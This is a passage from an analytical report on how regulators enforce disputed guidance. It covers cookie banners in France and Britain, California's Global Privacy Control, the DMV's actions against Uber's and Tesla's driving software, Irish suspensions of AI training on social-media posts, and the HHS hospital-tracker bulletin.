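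To see whether the campaign had worked, the CNIL's own researchers used a program called CookieViz on the 1,000 most popular websites in France. They counted third-party cookies, which come from companies other than the website itself, that appeared before a visitor made any choice. CNIL's *Evolution of practices on the Web regarding cookies* (2023) gives the results:

| Third-party cookies before any choice | January 2021 | August 2022 |
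|---|---|---|
| More than six | 24% of sites | 12% of sites |
| None | 20% of sites | 29% of sites |

Heavy tracking before consent therefore halved, but 71% of the sites still set at least one third-party cookie. Some of these cookies are necessary, so a site that set one may not have broken the law, and the CNIL stressed that it was not measuring compliance. The study also had no comparison group. Browser makers were restricting third-party cookies in the same years, so some sites might have cut back anyway. On the other hand, the count began three months after the new recommendation, so it missed any site that had changed immediately.

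Surveys suggest that the new buttons affected users' choices. In June 2022, 39% of French respondents said they refused cookies. MLex reported that the share who managed or refused them roughly doubled after the 2020 guidelines and then stayed fairly stable, with 37% generally refusing in December 2024. People do not always report their clicks accurately, but a large rise after refusal became easier fits the CNIL's argument about biased choices.

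Google's disputes with the CNIL continued after the banner fines. In September 2025 the regulator fined Google another €325 million and the fashion retailer Shein €150 million. According to Privacy Laws & Business' *CNIL fines Google €325 million and Shein €150 million*, Google had placed advertisements between Gmail users' emails without consent and set cookies without valid consent when people created accounts. TechRadar's *Google hit with massive French fine for inserting cookies and ads* reported that the cookie breach affected 74 million accounts.

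This case took about 16 months from the appointment of an investigator to the fine (CNIL, 2025). Alphabet's revenue had grown to $350 billion in 2024 (CNIL, 2025, English version of the decision), so the fine was less than half a day's revenue. Repeated fines had made Google redesign one screen, but the CNIL still needed a separate investigation to address the next one.

### Britain: letters to the biggest websites

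The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published guidance on cookies in July 2019 but didn't begin systematic checks of the largest websites until 2023, starting with the top 100. In November 2023 it wrote to 53 of them and, according to LBC's *Top websites act to ensure advertising cookie compliance after watchdog warning*, gave them 30 days to comply or face possible enforcement.

The ICO (2024) reported that 38 of the 53 had changed their banners by the end of January 2024 and that four had promised to do so within a month. Several others were working on subscriptions or on contextual advertising, which matches advertisements to the page instead of the reader. These sites may avoid the dispute by changing their business, as the invented Company C did when it replaced its ranking software.

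The ICO said it was developing an AI tool to find unlawful banners. But it had used no scanning software in the first round, according to its reply to a freedom-of-information request, *IC-294679-P8T7* (2024). Staff chose websites using May 2023 audience figures on where British people spent the most time online.

By January 2025 the ICO (2025) had assessed the top 200 websites and raised concerns with 134. It then extended the review to the top 1,000 and, by July, had written to all of them, according to its *Online tracking strategy update* (2025). Its staff checked three things:

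- whether a site set advertising cookies before the visitor chose;
- whether refusing them was as easy as accepting them;
- whether the site still set them without consent.

In December 2025 the ICO (2025) announced that 979 of the 1,000 had passed their most recent test. Of these, 415 passed without intervention and 564 improved after the ICO contacted them. Investigators had sent 17 preliminary enforcement notices, which warn that a binding order may follow. By April 2026 the number passing had risen to 992, according to the ICO's *Online tracking strategy update* (2026).

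The ICO also approached the companies that supply banners to nearly 80% of the top 500 websites, since one change to a supplier's standard template can improve many sites at once. Two of them, OneTrust and Usercentrics, developed UK templates based on the ICO's guidance. This probably helped smaller websites that would never have received a letter, although the ICO's published results do not show how many.

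### Why 99% may overstate what users get

The ICO designed the checks, ran them and announced the results. In *IC-371985-L8D1* (2025), sent in April 2025, it refused to name the websites or explain how it had chosen them, because disclosure could harm ongoing work. It withheld the dataset again in March 2026, in *IC-479478-B9S0* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot repeat the test on the same sites.

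Decision Marketing's *Most top UK websites still breaching cookie regulations* describes an independent audit that produced a very different figure. In 2026, the web agency ALT Agency opened 200 well-known websites in a clean browser, and 120 of them ran tracking cookies before anyone touched the banner.

The two results are compatible because ALT Agency counted analytics cookies, which measure how people use a site, while the ICO checked only advertising cookies. The agency also chose its own 200 sites from 20 sectors, and some may not be in the ICO's thousand. As Mondaq noted, British law now allows certain statistical cookies without consent if the site explains them and lets users object, so some of the 120 may have been within the law. A web agency also has a commercial interest in telling companies their websites need work. Still, a visitor to a site that passed the ICO's test may reasonably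 be surprised to find other trackers already running.

A cookie banner can also look compliant when the website is not. Freshfields described a French case in which the health website Doctissimo set non-essential cookies after visitors clicked "refuse all". A scan that records cookies after the click would catch this, which is a strong reason to test what websites do as well as how their banners look.

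### California: a signal instead of a banner

California lets companies sell personal data unless the person objects. Global Privacy Control saves people from objecting separately on every website. A user switches it on in a browser or add-on, which then sends each site a signal refusing the sale of their data.

Since 2020, state regulations had required companies to treat such browser settings as valid requests. In July 2021 the attorney general's office updated its published answers on the law to say that companies had to honour one specific signal, Global Privacy Control. The guidance applied an existing binding rule to a new tool, so a company that ignored the signal had less room to argue than Google had in France.

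The cosmetics retailer Sephora became the first public test in August 2022. The attorney general alleged that Sephora let outside companies track its customers in return for advertising and analytics services, that this exchange was a sale of data, and that Sephora ignored the signal. Sephora agreed to pay $1.2 million and honour the signal. The settlement bound only Sephora and produced no contested ruling on what counts as a sale, but it showed other retailers that the office was testing whether companies honoured the signal.

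A tester can send the opt-out signal to thousands of websites and check whether they keep passing data to advertisers. Ordinary users can easily see that a "refuse" button is missing, but to them a website that ignores the signal may look exactly like one that obeys it.

### What letters, fines and scanning achieved

Letters were the quickest way to change ordinary websites. In Britain, 38 of 53 large sites changed within about three months, whereas the ICO's investigation of the gambling company Sky Betting took nearly two years, according to Slaughter and May. Most websites probably had no strong view about the law and only needed to learn that someone had noticed them.

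A regulator's letters give websites little reason to change early, because a site that waits for one keeps everything it earned beforehand. Still, the ICO saw some websites change before they received a letter, perhaps because it had announced that it would work its way down the list.

The ICO issued no fines in its own campaign, but French fines contributed to the British results, which the law firm Slaughter and May described as change "with no fines required". Google brought its new buttons to Britain in 2022, after the CNIL had penalised it and more than a year before the ICO sent its first letters. Without the French cases, the ICO might have had to win the same argument against a company that had already ignored a warning letter.

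Fines were more useful against companies with a legal argument and a large profit to protect. The French approach of fining those companies directly and sending orders to the rest seems sensible, because a website that has merely neglected its banner may not need a penalty. This approach also limited the number of long cases the CNIL had to fight.

There is less evidence that automated scanning gets companies to comply. France used it to measure the market, and Britain achieved its first results without it. In the formula, software raises *q*, the chance that the regulator acts, only if someone follows up on the failures it finds. Scanning may help most later, when a regulator has to make sure that thousands of websites do not return to their old banners.

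### How long the cookie disputes took

The French and British figures start from the July 2019 guidance, and the Californian figures start from the answer the attorney general published in July 2021.

| | Time to binding act | Time to changed conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Google in France | About 30 months, to the second fine and order | About 33 months, to the "Reject all" button |
| Other French websites | About 22 months, to the first orders | Partial; heavy tracking had halved after about 37 months |
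| Large British websites | None apparent on the public record | About 77 months, to the result for the top 1,000 |
| California | About 13 months, to the Sephora settlement | About 13 months, to Sephora's agreement to change; not established for other websites |

For France, the table leaves out the June 2020 judgment, which came after about 11 months, because it upheld the principle without requiring any website to change. Google's first fine does not count either, because the CNIL had not yet ruled on how easily visitors could refuse cookies. Counting from the more specific October 2020 recommendation would reduce Google's figures to about 15 and 18 months.

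The British figure is high mainly because the ICO waited until November 2023 to send its first letters. It then took about 25 months to reach 979 of the 1,000 websites.

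## Suspending the right to operate: self-driving cars and AI training data

A suspension stops a company from earning money from a disputed practice while the two sides are still arguing, whereas a website that ignored the cookie guidance kept earning money from its banner until a regulator acted. In December 2016, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) took Uber's self-driving cars off the road a week after their public launch. The DMV could also suspend Tesla's licences, but it took more than three years to get the company to stop using a disputed name. In Europe, the Irish privacy regulator halted AI training by X and Meta in 2024 without fining either company.

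### Why a suspension works differently from a fine

The hypothetical company that earns €20 million a month from a disputed practice would earn €480 million if the courts took two years to settle the matter. If a regulator suspends the practice after one month, the company earns only €20 million and forgoes the same amount for each further month the dispute lasts. It therefore wants a quick ruling, whereas without the suspension it would benefit from delay. In the formula for open contest, the suspension shortens *T*, the time during which the company collects its gain.

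The regulator doesn't need to know how profitable the practice is, either. A fine deters only if it is big enough, but a suspension automatically costs a more profitable company more.

A licence may also cover far more than the disputed practice. If the same company earns another €80 million a month from ordinary sales under one licence, a 30-day suspension costs it about €100 million, five times what the practice earns in a month. The threat of suspension may then be enough to make the company stop the practice.

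### What California meant by an autonomous vehicle

California's Vehicle Code, reproduced by LegiScan, defines an autonomous vehicle as one with built-in technology that can drive it "without the active physical control or monitoring by a human operator". It excludes driver-assistance systems, such as adaptive cruise control and lane keeping, if they can't drive the car without that control or monitoring.

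Since 2014, companies have needed a DMV permit to test autonomous vehicles on public roads. The regulation, reprinted in Autoblog's *No sleeping in your autonomous car, warns California* (2014), set a fee of $150 for up to ten cars and 20 drivers, and $50 for each further batch. A permit for Uber's 16 cars would have cost about $200. The permit also required $5 million of insurance or equivalent cover, trained test drivers, and reports of collisions and of times a driver had to switch the technology off.

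Uber argued that it needed no permit because its cars could not yet drive without a person watching them. Anthony Levandowski, who ran its self-driving programme, made this argument in *Statement from Anthony Levandowski on Self-Driving in San Francisco*. He compared the cars to Teslas using Autopilot, which thousands of people drove in the Bay Area without a permit. He also complained that the DMV had not explained how Uber's technology differed, and had known about the cars for more than a month before it demanded a permit.

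The DMV looked at what the technology was built to do, whether or not someone was watching it. Its deputy counsel, Brian Soublet, told Uber that the company's car fitted the definition because it had integrated autonomous technology.

The words "capability" and "monitoring" leave some room for Uber's reading, because a car that would crash without someone watching is arguably not capable of driving without monitoring. But the 2014 regulation required every test driver either to control the car or to be "actively monitoring the vehicle's operations". Companies test prototypes because nearly all of them still need such a person. If that need took a car outside the definition, hardly any test car would require a permit.

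Uber's comparison with Tesla was stronger, because both companies' cars steered themselves under supervision but only Uber had to apply. Still, Uber was developing cars that would eventually carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, and it had announced the San Francisco service as a way to improve "self-driving technology". Uber was telling customers that the cars drove themselves, which made it hard to deny this to the DMV.

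In March 2017, the California DMV proposed to remove the doubt. In its draft *Express Terms*, it added that the presence of an employee to monitor the car "shall not affect" whether the car counts as an autonomous test vehicle. The addition suggests that the DMV saw the old text as open to argument, even if it thought Uber's argument was wrong.

### Uber's week in San Francisco

The disagreement began well before the launch. In *Uber dismissed warnings about its illegal self-driving test for months, emails show*, Hawkins describes emails that The Verge obtained through a public records request. On 21 September 2016, Soublet wrote to Levandowski that an autonomous vehicle needed a permit and that applying would be "the better course". Levandowski replied the next day that he "politely" disagreed and that a permit would reinforce the "misperception" that Uber was running autonomous vehicles.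 The DMV offered to speed up the application.

Uber opened the service to passengers on 14 December without a permit. Transport Topics' *California DMV Calls Uber's San Francisco Self-Driving Cars Illegal* reported that the DMV had learned of the plan only two days earlier, and that Soublet told Levandowski the day before the launch that the cars should not be on the road without a permit. On launch day the department sent a letter, which Quartz published in full in *California's DMV says Uber "must cease" operating its self-driving cars* (2016). In it, the department pointed out that 20 other companies had permits, covering 130 cars, and threatened to seek a court injunction if Uber did not stop immediately.

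Uber carried on, and two days later Neri and Tigno (2016), in *Department of Motor Vehicles' Communication to Uber*, repeated the threat on behalf of the state's attorney general. Meanwhile a video showed one of the cars driving through a red light. Uber blamed the human driver, but Hawkins reports that sources told the *New York Times* the car had been driving itself.

On 21 December the DMV revoked the registrations of all 16 cars, without which Uber could not use them on public roads. *Uber pulls self-driving cars from California roads* (Thanawala, 2016) reports that the department said it had issued the registrations improperly because Uber had not marked the cars as test vehicles. This reason assumed the DMV's interpretation, since only test vehicles need that marking, but the department never had to prove that interpretation in court. Uber stopped the same day. In a statement quoted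 in *Uber Suspends Its Self-Driving Car Test in San Francisco* (Kokalitcheva, 2016), it promised to work for "statewide rules" but did not say it had misread the existing ones.

Uber sent the cars to Arizona, whose government welcomed them "with open arms", according to Automotive Fleet's *Uber Ends Self-Driving Pilot in San Francisco* (2016). Fortune (2017) reported that by early March 2017 the company was discussing an application with the DMV. Uber received a California permit later that month.

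Hawkins thought Uber probably fought over a $200 permit to avoid publishing how often its drivers had to take over. Levandowski presented the dispute as a matter of principle, arguing that similar technologies should be treated alike. Uber gained one week of public rides and lost several months of testing in its home city.

### Tesla's "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving"

By contrast, Tesla and the DMV agreed that the company's cars were not autonomous vehicles, but the DMV objected that Tesla advertised them as if they were.

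Tesla's Autopilot combines automatic cruise control, steering and lane changes. Full Self-Driving, which cost $12,000 in 2022, extends the assistance to city streets and traffic signals. Both need constant supervision. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV accuses Tesla of falsely advertising Autopilot and Full Self-Driving features* (2022) reports that the DMV filed formal accusations against Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California on 28 July 2022. The DMV objected to the two names and to website text suggesting that owners need only get in and say where they wanted to go. The website also warned that drivers had to supervise the car, but the DMV considered that a disclaimer contradicting the main claim "does not cure the violation".

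In draft regulations of autumn 2016, the DMV had already proposed to bar terms such as "self-driving" and "auto-pilot" from advertising for cars that were not autonomous. But it brought no case against Tesla until 2022. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023), the company argued in its defence that the DMV had known about "Autopilot" since 2014 and "Full Self-Driving" since 2016 and had implicitly approved both by doing nothing. Tesla also claimed that the advertising rules violated its constitutional right to free speech.

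Tesla made a third argument in June 2024, when it asked to end the case before a full hearing. Its lawyers argued that "full self-driving capability" described what the cars would be able to do after future software updates. Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024) reported that Juliet Cox, the administrative law judge, let the case proceed so the DMV could present its evidence.

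Cox heard that evidence over five days in July 2025. Tesla brought in a polling expert, but Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling* reported that the company's own survey found that about a third of buyers were at least partly confused by the names. In November Cox concluded that both names were misleading. She placed "Autopilot" in "a long but unlawful tradition" of ambiguous advertising and called "Full Self-Driving" "unambiguously false". She proposed suspending both licences for 30 days.

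On 16 December 2025 the DMV adopted her findings but softened the penalty. It put the suspension of Tesla's manufacturing licence on hold permanently, and gave the company 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" before its dealer licence would be suspended, according to the California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" during the case. The company objected that no customer had come forward to complain and promised that sales would continue uninterrupted, in a statement quoted in Transport Topics' *California Set to Suspend Tesla Sales Over Autopilot*.

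Tesla gave way to the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). It ended Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada in January 2026, Electrek reported. On 17 February, the DMV confirmed in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) that the company had stopped using the Autopilot name in its Californian marketing and would therefore keep its licences.

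Four days before that announcement, Tesla had sued the DMV to overturn the decision. heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling* reported that the company felt the department had baselessly portrayed it as a fraud. The case also has financial stakes for Tesla, because customers and crash victims who sue the company can cite an official finding that its advertising was misleading. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

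Customers have had less success in a separate case. In October 2026 a US appeals court threw out an order that had allowed Californian buyers to sue as a group over Tesla's self-driving claims, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). Because the DMV announced no fine or refunds, its case has so far left Tesla with the money it earned under the disputed names.

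### Why one dispute took a week and the other took years

The two powers required very different procedures, although they looked similar. The DMV could revoke Uber's registrations itself, on the ground that it should never have issued them. To suspend Tesla's licences, it had to file accusations, prove them at a hearing and wait for a judge's proposed decision.

The two cases also raised different questions. It was easy to check whether Uber held a permit, and the parties disputed only the legal definition. Tesla hired a polling expert because whether an advertisement misleads people depends on what they understand by it.

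The DMV caused some of the delay. It opened its investigation of Tesla in May 2021, filed accusations 14 months later and then, according to the Los Angeles Times, spent another year on research before it asked for a hearing date. The agency may have been careful because Tesla was a large opponent, but Tesla could keep using the names in the meantime.

Taking Uber's 16 experimental cars off the road inconvenienced few people outside the company, but closing Tesla's dealerships or its large factory near San Francisco would have hurt buyers and workers who had nothing to do with the advertising. The DMV's behaviour fits Parrillo's observation that agencies hesitate to use their most severe penalties. The DMV's director, Steve Gordon, wanted to give Tesla "one more chance", as quoted in Insurance Journal's *California Regulator Puts Tesla Sales Suspension Order on Hold* (2025).

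Once Tesla faced a deadline, though, it moved about as quickly as Uber had after the DMV's first private warning. It had defended the names for more than three years, but it changed its marketing within about two months of the decision. The threat of suspension worked when it became specific. Until then, suspension was a distant risk, like a possible fine, and Tesla kept benefiting from the names.

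### X and the posts that trained Grok

The European disputes over AI training concerned data that companies already held. On 7 May 2024, X, formerly Twitter, began using its European users' public posts to train its chatbot Grok. X had turned this on by default, so people who objected had to find the setting and turn it off, according to Silicon Republic's *DPC says X has paused processing EU user data after court order* (2024).

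X needed no permit to do this, so the Irish Data Protection Commission had nothing to revoke. Instead it used section 134 of Ireland's Data Protection Act, which lets the commission seek a High Court order to suspend, restrict or prohibit the use of personal data when it sees an urgent need to protect people's rights. The commission applied in early August 2024, the first time a lead regulator under the GDPR had brought such a case.

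X resisted at first. According to Echo Live's *Twitter agrees to temporarily stop processing European user data to train AI*, the company claimed that it might be unable to offer its platform to Europeans at all if the action succeeded. The claim is surprising because the platform had operated in Europe for years before Grok existed. It may have reflected the breadth of the order the commission wanted, or X may have been warning the court about how many users a suspension would affect.

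On 8 August, before any ruling, X agreed to suspend its use of the posts. The agreement covered personal data in public posts that X had processed between 7 May and 1 August, according to *The DPC welcomes X's agreement to suspend its processing of personal data* (2024). X gave the promise as an undertaking to the High Court, which can punish a company for breaking one. The Data Protection Commission (2024) announced that X made the undertaking permanent on 4 September and that the court then struck out the case.

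The commission got what it wanted within weeks of going to court, but the settlement was narrow. The Irish Times' *High Court dispute between X and data regulator is resolved* (2024) describes an undertaking tied to data from those three months. The undertaking did not establish whether X could lawfully train on later posts, and the High Court never decided whether the original training had been legal. The commission opened a formal inquiry into X's use of public posts for Grok in April 2025 and does not appear to have published a decision by early December 2026.

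### Meta's pause

In March 2024, before it started, Meta told Ireland's Data Protection Commission that it wanted to train its AI models on public posts by adult Facebook and Instagram users in Europe. The commission found several problems with the plan and raised them with the company, according to the *DPC statement on Meta AI*.

The commission initially wanted to approve the project and asked for a halt only after protests, according to heise online's *Meta cancels AI training with data under GDPR for the time being*. The privacy group noyb had filed complaints in June. Wolters Kluwer's *Meta's AI Arriving in Europe* reported that noyb asked regulators to use the GDPR's emergency procedure, partly because nobody could reverse the training afterwards. Norway had used its emergency power against Meta's advertising a year earlier, so the company had reason to take the request seriously.

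Meta met the Irish regulator on 13 June, according to the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information's *AI training with personal data on Instagram and Facebook* (2024). The next day it paused the training, which Silicon Republic reported was due to begin on 26 June. In a statement quoted by TRT World, Meta said it was "disappointed", called the request to pause a step backwards for European innovation, and warned that without local information it could offer Europeans only "a second-rate experience". It also postponed the launch of its AI assistant in Europe.

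Meta disagreed with the regulator's view but complied by stopping, so it was not openly contesting that view in the sense used here. Complying gave it a strong interest in getting an answer. In September 2024 the Irish commission asked the European Data Protection Board for an opinion on AI training. In December the Board replied that companies could in principle rely on legitimate interests instead of consent, but it left national regulators to judge each case.

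Meta returned in April 2025 with a revised plan that included clearer notices and a simpler objection form. The Irish commission did not stop the plan. In May a higher regional court in Cologne refused a German consumer group's request for an urgent injunction, and Meta began training at the end of that month, about 11 months later than planned. There appears to have been no binding decision against the training as of early December 2026.

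Cooperation may have served Meta better than resistance served X. Meta lost almost a year in a fast-moving market, but it ended up with a plan that its main regulator had examined and a German court had declined to block. X had already used some of the posts before anyone intervened, and it still faced an inquiry into that use the following year. The comparison is imperfect, because Meta's long experience with European regulators may have made it more cautious from the start. Still, the two cases suggest that a regulator gets more from a pause before training than after it, because a company's promise to stop using certain posts doesn't remove what a model has already learned from them.

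### What limits the power to suspend

A regulator can suspend an activity only if it has a legal means of stopping it. The DMV used registrations and licences, and the Irish commission used a special court procedure. Many AI products need no permit or registration before launch, although the EU's AI Act lets authorities restrict or recall some models. Without such a power, a regulator that objects to a product has to prove a breach before asking for changes.

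A suspension also applies only within the regulator's jurisdiction. Uber moved its cars to Arizona within days, much as leveraged lending moved to nonbanks when supervisors pressed the large banks. In March 2018 one of Uber's test cars struck and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona, and the state's governor then suspended Uber's testing there. California's rules might not have prevented the accident, but Arizona residents took on a risk that California had declined to accept without a permit. Companies have more trouble avoiding the GDPR by moving data, because the law protects people in Europe wherever a company runs its computers.

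The most serious objection is that the regulator may be wrong. Suppose the invented company has a 30% chance of winning in court, and the case takes 24 months. If the regulator suspends the practice throughout, the company loses €480 million, so the expected cost of a mistaken suspension is €144 million (30% of €480 million). The company may never recover that money, since the court would rule long after the sales were lost.

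Leaving the practice alone can also be a mistake. If it harms the public by *h* a month and the regulator has a 70% chance of being right, the expected harm over the same period is 0.7 × 24 × *h*. Suspension does less expected damage than waiting when

**0.7 × h > 0.3 × €20 million**

which means when the harm exceeds about €8.6 million a month. This treats the company's profit as the whole value of the practice, so it leaves out customers who would miss the product. It also assumes that harm can be expressed in money, which is difficult for privacy and more difficult for a death on the road.

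The calculation helps explain why the four cases went as they did. Cars that run red lights are an immediate danger to life, and a delay of a few weeks would have cost Uber relatively little if it had been right. Tesla's misleading names were also dangerous if they led drivers to trust the software too much, but closing its dealerships would have been extremely expensive. A shorter suspension, or one limited to the disputed feature, would have given the DMV a more credible threat much earlier. For example, if the law had allowed it, the department could have sought to stop Tesla from selling Full Self-Driving under that name while letting it continue to sell cars.

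A suspension can also leave bad guidance uncorrected. A company that is 90% sure it has read the law correctly may still give in, because two years without revenue would cost more than complying. Uber had at least an arguable point about Tesla, but no judge considered it. Fast court review would reduce this problem, and would help a small company with one product more than Uber or Meta, which could afford to wait.

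### How long the four disputes took

None of these disputes began with a formal guidance document, so the starting points vary. Uber's figures run from the DMV's public letter, Tesla's from the accusations of July 2022, X's from the start of the disputed training, and Meta's from the month it told the regulator of its plans.

| | Time to binding act | Time to changed conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Uber | 7 days, to the revoked registrations | 7 days, to the end of the San Francisco service |
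| Tesla | About 41 months, to the DMV's decision | About 43 months, to confirmation that it had dropped "Autopilot" |
| X | About 3 months, to the undertaking in court | About 3 months, for the posts covered by the undertaking |
| Meta | None | About 3 months, to the pause; training went ahead after about 14 months |

If counted from the DMV's private email of September 2016, both of Uber's figures would be about three months. The department's announcements date its accusations against Tesla to November 2023, which would reduce Tesla's figures to about 25 and 27 months, but the Los Angeles Times reported the first complaints in August 2022. If counted from the draft regulations of 2016, which only proposed a new rule, both of Tesla's figures would be more than nine years. X's undertaking counts as a binding act here because the company had to obey it, although X agreed to it and no judge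 ruled on the commission's interpretation.

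## When the regulator loses or gives way

Uber and Tesla eventually stopped doing what the California DMV objected to. A compliance gap can also close when a court strikes down the regulator's interpretation, the regulator revises it, or politicians end it. All three have happened in the United States, in disputes over hospital websites, medical software, car loans and crypto assets, though only the hospitals persuaded a judge that the regulator was wrong.

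### Trackers on hospital websites

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) limits what American hospitals, doctors and insurers may do with health information. It protects information that relates to someone's health or care and either identifies the person or gives a "reasonable basis" for identifying them. A test result with a name on it clearly qualifies, but a visit to a web page is harder to classify.

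Many hospital websites contain trackers, pieces of code from outside companies such as Google and Meta. The trackers show a hospital which pages people read and which advertisements bring in patients. In return, the outside company usually receives at least the address of the page and the visitor's IP address, a number that identifies an internet connection.

In December 2022 the US Department of Health and Human Services published a bulletin on online trackers. In one example, a tracker linked a visitor's IP address to a page about a particular illness, which visitors could read without logging in. The department considered that combination protected health information, so a hospital would need the visitor's permission or a contract in which the tracker's supplier accepted duties under HIPAA. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Privacy and Cybersecurity Client Alert* described suppliers willing to sign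 such a contract as difficult, if not impossible, to find.

In July 2023 the department and the Federal Trade Commission warned about 130 hospitals and telehealth providers that trackers on their sites might be breaking the law. The American Hospital Association, a Texas association and two Texas health systems sued that November, according to Nixon Peabody's *Portions of OCR's Bulletin on Online Tracking Technologies Deemed Unlawful* (2024). In *Judge rules in favor of AHA, vacating HHS online tracking bulletin* (2024), the American Hospital Association called the bulletin a rule "masquerading as guidance" and complained that hospitals could no longer analyse their own web traffic or share health information as easily with the public.

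The department revised the bulletin in March 2024, days before its written arguments were due in court. Under the new version, the combination of IP address and page visit counted only if the visit related to the visitor's own health. A patient looking for a cancer specialist would be covered, but a student writing an essay about cancer care would not, even though the hospital would see no difference between the two visits.

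### Why the Texas court ruled for the hospitals

Judge Mark Pittman first had to decide whether the hospitals could sue over guidance. The department argued that the bulletin was not binding, and that a hospital would face legal consequences only after an enforcement case, which it could then challenge. Meta lost to a similar argument when it sued over the European Data Protection Board's opinion.

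The department lost in the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas. In the court's *Opinion & Order* (2024), Judge Pittman held that the department had taken a definite position on what counts as protected information, and that if this position was new, so were the duties that followed from it. He relied on Supreme Court rulings that a company can challenge an agency's final position without first risking serious penalties. The department's disclaimer that the revised bulletin lacked the force of law did not change the outcome.

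On the main question, Pittman held that the department had expanded a definition that Congress had written unambiguously, as DLA Piper's *Court vacates OCR's unlawful expansion of HIPAA* (2024) explained. Someone who knows that a person visited a web page about an illness may guess that the person has it, but the visit doesn't reveal this. The revised test was worse for hospitals because it depended on a motive they could learn only by asking every visitor. Pittman ruled on 20 June 2024, eight days before the Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference, but deference would not have saved the bulletin because he found the definition clear.

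The department still had a reasonable concern. Meta can often match a website visitor to a Facebook account, and many people who read about a disease do have it. Trackers can also send Meta information that reveals far more than a page visit does. In *PixelConfig*, Ghani, Vekaria and Shafiq (2026) found a clinic whose tracker notified Meta when a visitor clicked a button to schedule an HIV test.

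Pittman's *Final Judgment* for the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas declared only the disputed combination unlawful. The rest of the revised bulletin remained in place, including its advice on patient portals that require a login, according to Holland & Knight's *American Hospital Assn. v. Becerra* (2024). The department appealed but withdrew the appeal on 29 August 2024, so no higher court reviewed the decision (Proskauer, *HHS OCR Withdraws Appeal Following Unlawful Declaration of Online Tracking Technologies Bulletin*, 2024). HHS's web page, *Use of Online Tracking Technologies by HIPAA Covered Entities and Business Associates*, carries a notice about the ruling above the bulletin.

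One judge therefore agreed with the hospitals on one important point of law. The hospitals did not have to outlast the department, because the judge ruled within eight months of their suing.

### How many hospitals kept their trackers

Two studies from before the bulletin give a baseline: *Prevalence of Third-Party Data Tracking by US Hospital Websites* (Niforatos, Zheutlin and Sussman, 2021) and *Widespread Third-Party Tracking On Hospital Websites Poses Privacy Risks For Patients* (Friedman and colleagues, 2023). *User Information Sharing and Hospital Website Privacy Policies* (McCoy, Wu and colleagues, 2024) covers a random national sample checked about a year after the bulletin. By July 2026, the HIPAA Journal had also reported on a commercial scan in *Study of Healthcare Websites Shows Widespread and Risky Use of Tracking*.

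| Study | Sample | Date | Sites with trackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Niforatos and colleagues | 61 major hospitals | June 2021 | 100% (advertising trackers) |
| Friedman and colleagues | 3,747 hospital homepages | August 2021 | 98.6% (any third party) |
| McCoy and colleagues | 100 hospitals | November 2023 to January 2024 | 96% (any third party) |
| The HIPAA Journal | 59 large hospitals and clinics | Reported by July 2026 | 73% (advertising or marketing trackers) |

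The fall from 98.6% to 96% could easily be chance. McCoy and colleagues sampled only 100 hospitals and put the true share between 90.1% and 98.9%, a range that includes the earlier figure. Cookies from outside companies did become somewhat less common, falling from over 94% of homepages in 2021 (Iversen, 2023, *US hospital websites have a data sharing problem*) to 86% in the later sample.

*Beyond the click* (Atasoy, McDonough and Zhang, 2025) reached a similar conclusion from archived copies of the websites of 1,201 large hospitals. It found tracking pixels (small pieces of code that report what visitors do) in 66% of its yearly observations from 2012 to 2023. This average is lower than the other figures partly because it includes early years when fewer hospitals used pixels. The study found no substantial decline in recent years, but its data end about a year after the bulletin.

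These studies count a site with one harmless analytics tool the same as a site that sends appointment requests to an advertiser. Ghani and colleagues looked at a single product, the Meta Pixel, on archived copies of 18,327 American health websites and 10,000 popular websites of all kinds:

| Sites with the Meta Pixel | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | Change, 2022 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health websites | 2,121 | 1,626 | 1,267 | −40% |
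| Popular websites | 1,688 | 1,442 | 1,240 | −27% |

If health websites had followed the general decline, about 1,560 would still have had the pixel in 2024. The actual number was nearly 300 lower, which suggests that something specific to healthcare was discouraging its use. However, when the researchers compared the archive with live websites, they found it had missed about 40% of the pixels on health sites.

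Meta also changed the pixel. From 2023 it placed some websites under a setting that is supposed to hide the exact page a person visited. The researchers could read the configuration of only 67 health websites. In 2024 the setting covered 34.3% of these, compared with 8.7% of popular websites. A hospital might therefore have sent Meta less information without deciding to.

Hedy & Hopp, a healthcare marketing firm, reported the sharpest drop. It found tracking pixels at 55% of providers in 2024 and 30% in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lawsuits, HHS Pressure Drive Drop in Pixel Use on Health Sites* (2025). But the firm also found that only 28% had removed every pixel by 2025, so the 30% must refer to a narrower group of tools and can't be compared directly with the 98% from 2021.

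Together, the studies suggest that most hospitals kept some kind of tracker, while a growing number removed the riskier ones. Most of those that kept trackers probably said nothing publicly about it, but one senior marketer told the head of Hedy & Hopp that he wanted the department to sue because he expected to win.

### Private lawsuits after the bulletin

Besides the department's bulletin, lawsuits gave hospitals a reason to remove trackers. Patients had been suing hospitals since at least 2019, and Mass General Brigham and the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute paid $18 million to settle one case. Piwik PRO estimated that healthcare settlements over tracking totaled more than $100 million between 2023 and 2025, the HIPAA Journal reported. Piwik PRO sells a privacy-focused alternative to Google Analytics, so it benefits if hospitals are worried.

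The Texas ruling did not stop patients from suing over trackers, because they sue under other laws. Andrew Coffman, a healthcare litigator, told Bloomberg Government that the vast majority of defendants would get these suits dismissed, but the rest could face demands for a few million dollars. Many providers therefore removed trackers from patient portals and from pages about conditions such as HIV, even though the ruling had made it less necessary under HIPAA to remove them from the condition pages.

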